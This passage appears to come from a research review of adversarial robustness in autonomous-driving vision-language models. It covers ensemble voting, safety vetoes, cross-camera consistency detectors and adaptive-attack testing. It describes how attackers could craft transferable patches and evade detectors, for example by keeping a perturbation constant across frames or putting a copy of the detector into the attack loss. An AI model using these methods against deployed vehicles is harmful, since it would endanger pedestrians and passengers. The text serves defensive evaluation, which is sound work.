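If the models fail independently, the vote fails in 65% of frames, compared with 60% for a single model. If they always fail together, the vote also fails in 60%. When failures are independent, voting helps only if each model fails less than half the time. At a 40% failure rate, for example, the vote would fail in 35% of frames.

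When three models each fail in 60% of frames, a majority vote can do better than a single model only if the failures follow an unusual pattern. In the best case, all three models fail together in 40% of frames and exactly one fails in each of the others, so the vote fails in 40%. An attacker who makes one patch for all the models has no reason to produce that pattern.

Fernandez and colleagues report that combining their three driving models lowered the attack success rate by 12.7 percentage points for Dolphins, 8.3 for OmniDrive and 15.2 for LeapVAD, leaving success rates of 58% to 64%. Subtracting these reductions from the crosswalk rates doesn't give that range. The results are 63.3%, 76.1% and 56.5% for patches tested on the model they were made on, and 51.6%, 61.5% and 48.3% for the universal patch.

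The reductions are also larger than a simple majority vote should achieve. If the models failed independently at their published crosswalk rates, the vote would fail in 73% of frames with Dolphins' patch, 81% with OmniDrive's and 78% with LeapVAD's. With LeapVAD's patch, the vote would do worse than LeapVAD alone. No pattern of failures could bring the rate for this patch below 54.5%, so a result of 56.5% would need an almost ideal pattern. Fernandez and colleagues may have used another voting rule, but they don't state one. They also don't report how the combination performed without a patch or whether anyone optimised a patch against it.

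A safety veto, in which the car brakes whenever any model recommends it, could do better than a majority vote. If three models each miss the pedestrian in 60% of frames and their failures are independent, all three miss in only 22% of frames. If they always fail together, the rate stays at 60%. A veto also increases needless braking. Three independent models that each brake wrongly in 5% of clean frames would together do so in 14%. Finally, a veto requires an action that is clearly safe, and sudden braking on a highway may not be.

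In a voting ensemble, diversity among the models matters more than their number. Three driving VLMs with the same frozen encoder may take three times as much compute to run as one and still fail on the same images. A team choosing models for the ensemble should measure how often they fail together under attack, because this can't be worked out from their separate failure rates.

### Consistency across frames and cameras

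*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that works outside the driving model. It compares overlapping views from three cameras and checks each set against the previous one. It labels the input as normal or as one of three attacks: blur from sound waves, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, or ghost objects added to the image. A car that receives a warning could stop safely, whatever the driving model recommends.

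Sahu and colleagues tested the attacks in CARLA on TransFuser and InterFuser, two driving models that aren't VLMs. As in a transfer attack, the attacker could use a substitute model but could not query the victim. But the detector was trained on examples of the same three attacks it had to recognise, so its results don't show whether it would detect a perturbation made on CLIP. The researchers concede that stronger adaptive attacks on detectors exist but doubt that these are feasible in real time, a limit that doesn't apply to an attacker who prepares a printed patch in advance.

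Some existing attacks would pass simple consistency checks without any changes. Zhang and colleagues added the same perturbation δ to every frame of a video. The difference between two attacked frames is then

(next frame + δ) − (frame + δ) = next frame − frame

so, except where colours reach black or white, a check on pixel differences finds nothing. A printed patch is a real object that overlapping cameras see in the right place and that moves correctly through the scene. Its effect on the answers can also last too long for a filter that waits for several frames to agree.

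Bin Jahlan and colleagues already require their perturbations to mislead the model without compromising spatial or temporal consistency. However, the temporal stage of their attack pushes the vectors of neighbouring frames apart. Comparing vectors instead of pixels might reveal this, until an attacker also optimises the perturbations to evade such a detector.

Any such check lowers accuracy on clean frames by raising false alarms. At the 20 frames per second of the AD² simulations, a detector that wrongly flags one clean frame in a thousand raises a false alarm about every 50 seconds. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would make false alarms rarer but delay the response to a real attack.

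### Why old perturbations flatter a defence

Almost any change to a victim makes it less like the substitute, so an old perturbation may lose strength even if the new version is just as fragile. In an invented example, a perturbation made on CLIP lowers a model's score by 10 points. The developer fine-tunes the encoder, and the drop shrinks to 4 points. An attacker then fine-tunes a substitute in a similar way and raises the drop to 9. A developer who tested only with the old images would conclude that fine-tuning had removed 60% of the damage, although it removed only 10% against the new attack.

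A stronger attack alone can expose the same problem. FARE kept LLaVA at 25.9% accuracy under the standard attack but only 14.2% under the stronger one, with the budget unchanged. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness* also used the stronger attack to retest prompts that warn the model the image may be adversarial. The warning helped ordinary LLaVA only marginally, though it had seemed useful in earlier work.

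For a fair transfer test, the tester gives the attacker a description of the defence but not the victim's weights. The attacker can then apply the same kind of defence to the substitute:

| Defence | What an adaptive attacker changes |
|---|---|
| Robust encoder | Uses a public robust encoder as the substitute as well as CLIP |
| Purification or noise | Computes the perturbation through the purifier, averaging over its random choices |
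| Voting | Optimises one perturbation on several different models |
| Consistency check | Adds a copy of the detector to the loss |

A robust encoder needs this test because earlier experiments found that attacks transfer well between robust encoders derived from CLIP. The tester should also give the attacker a realistic amount of computing time, since a defence may appear to work only because the attack stopped early.

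### Resisting transfer but failing white-box tests

In AutoTrust, Dolphins kept nearly all of its accuracy under a transferred attack and almost none under a white-box attack. A developer who sees such a result can infer that perturbations made on the tested substitute do little harm at that budget, but not that the model is robust. A small perturbation that defeats the model exists, and the attacker failed to find it using the substitute.

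Adversarial images computed on CLIP may fail to fool a different model even if that model has no defence. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) calls this "proxy" robustness and reports it for ALIGN, another image-text model. In *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) report that driving VLMs can withstand unseen attacks without adversarial training. However, an attack the model has never seen can be much weaker than one designed for it.

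The protection in such a case depends on the attacker not knowing the model, and it may disappear if the weights leak, if the attacker identifies a public encoder inside the model or if an online interface allows queries. A car maker can't easily replace the model in every vehicle on the day this happens. Testing attacks made on several substitute models, including the base model the developers started from, shows how close an outsider already is to a working attack.

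White-box robustness is stronger evidence than robustness to transferred attacks because it also limits what transferred attacks can do at the same perturbation budget, but only if the white-box attack was good. When a transferred perturbation does more damage than the white-box one, as happened with FGSM on DriveLM, the white-box test has missed a weakness and the tester should repeat it with a better attack. A model that ignores the image will pass both the white-box and transfer tests, so the black-image test used by Xie and colleagues provides another check.
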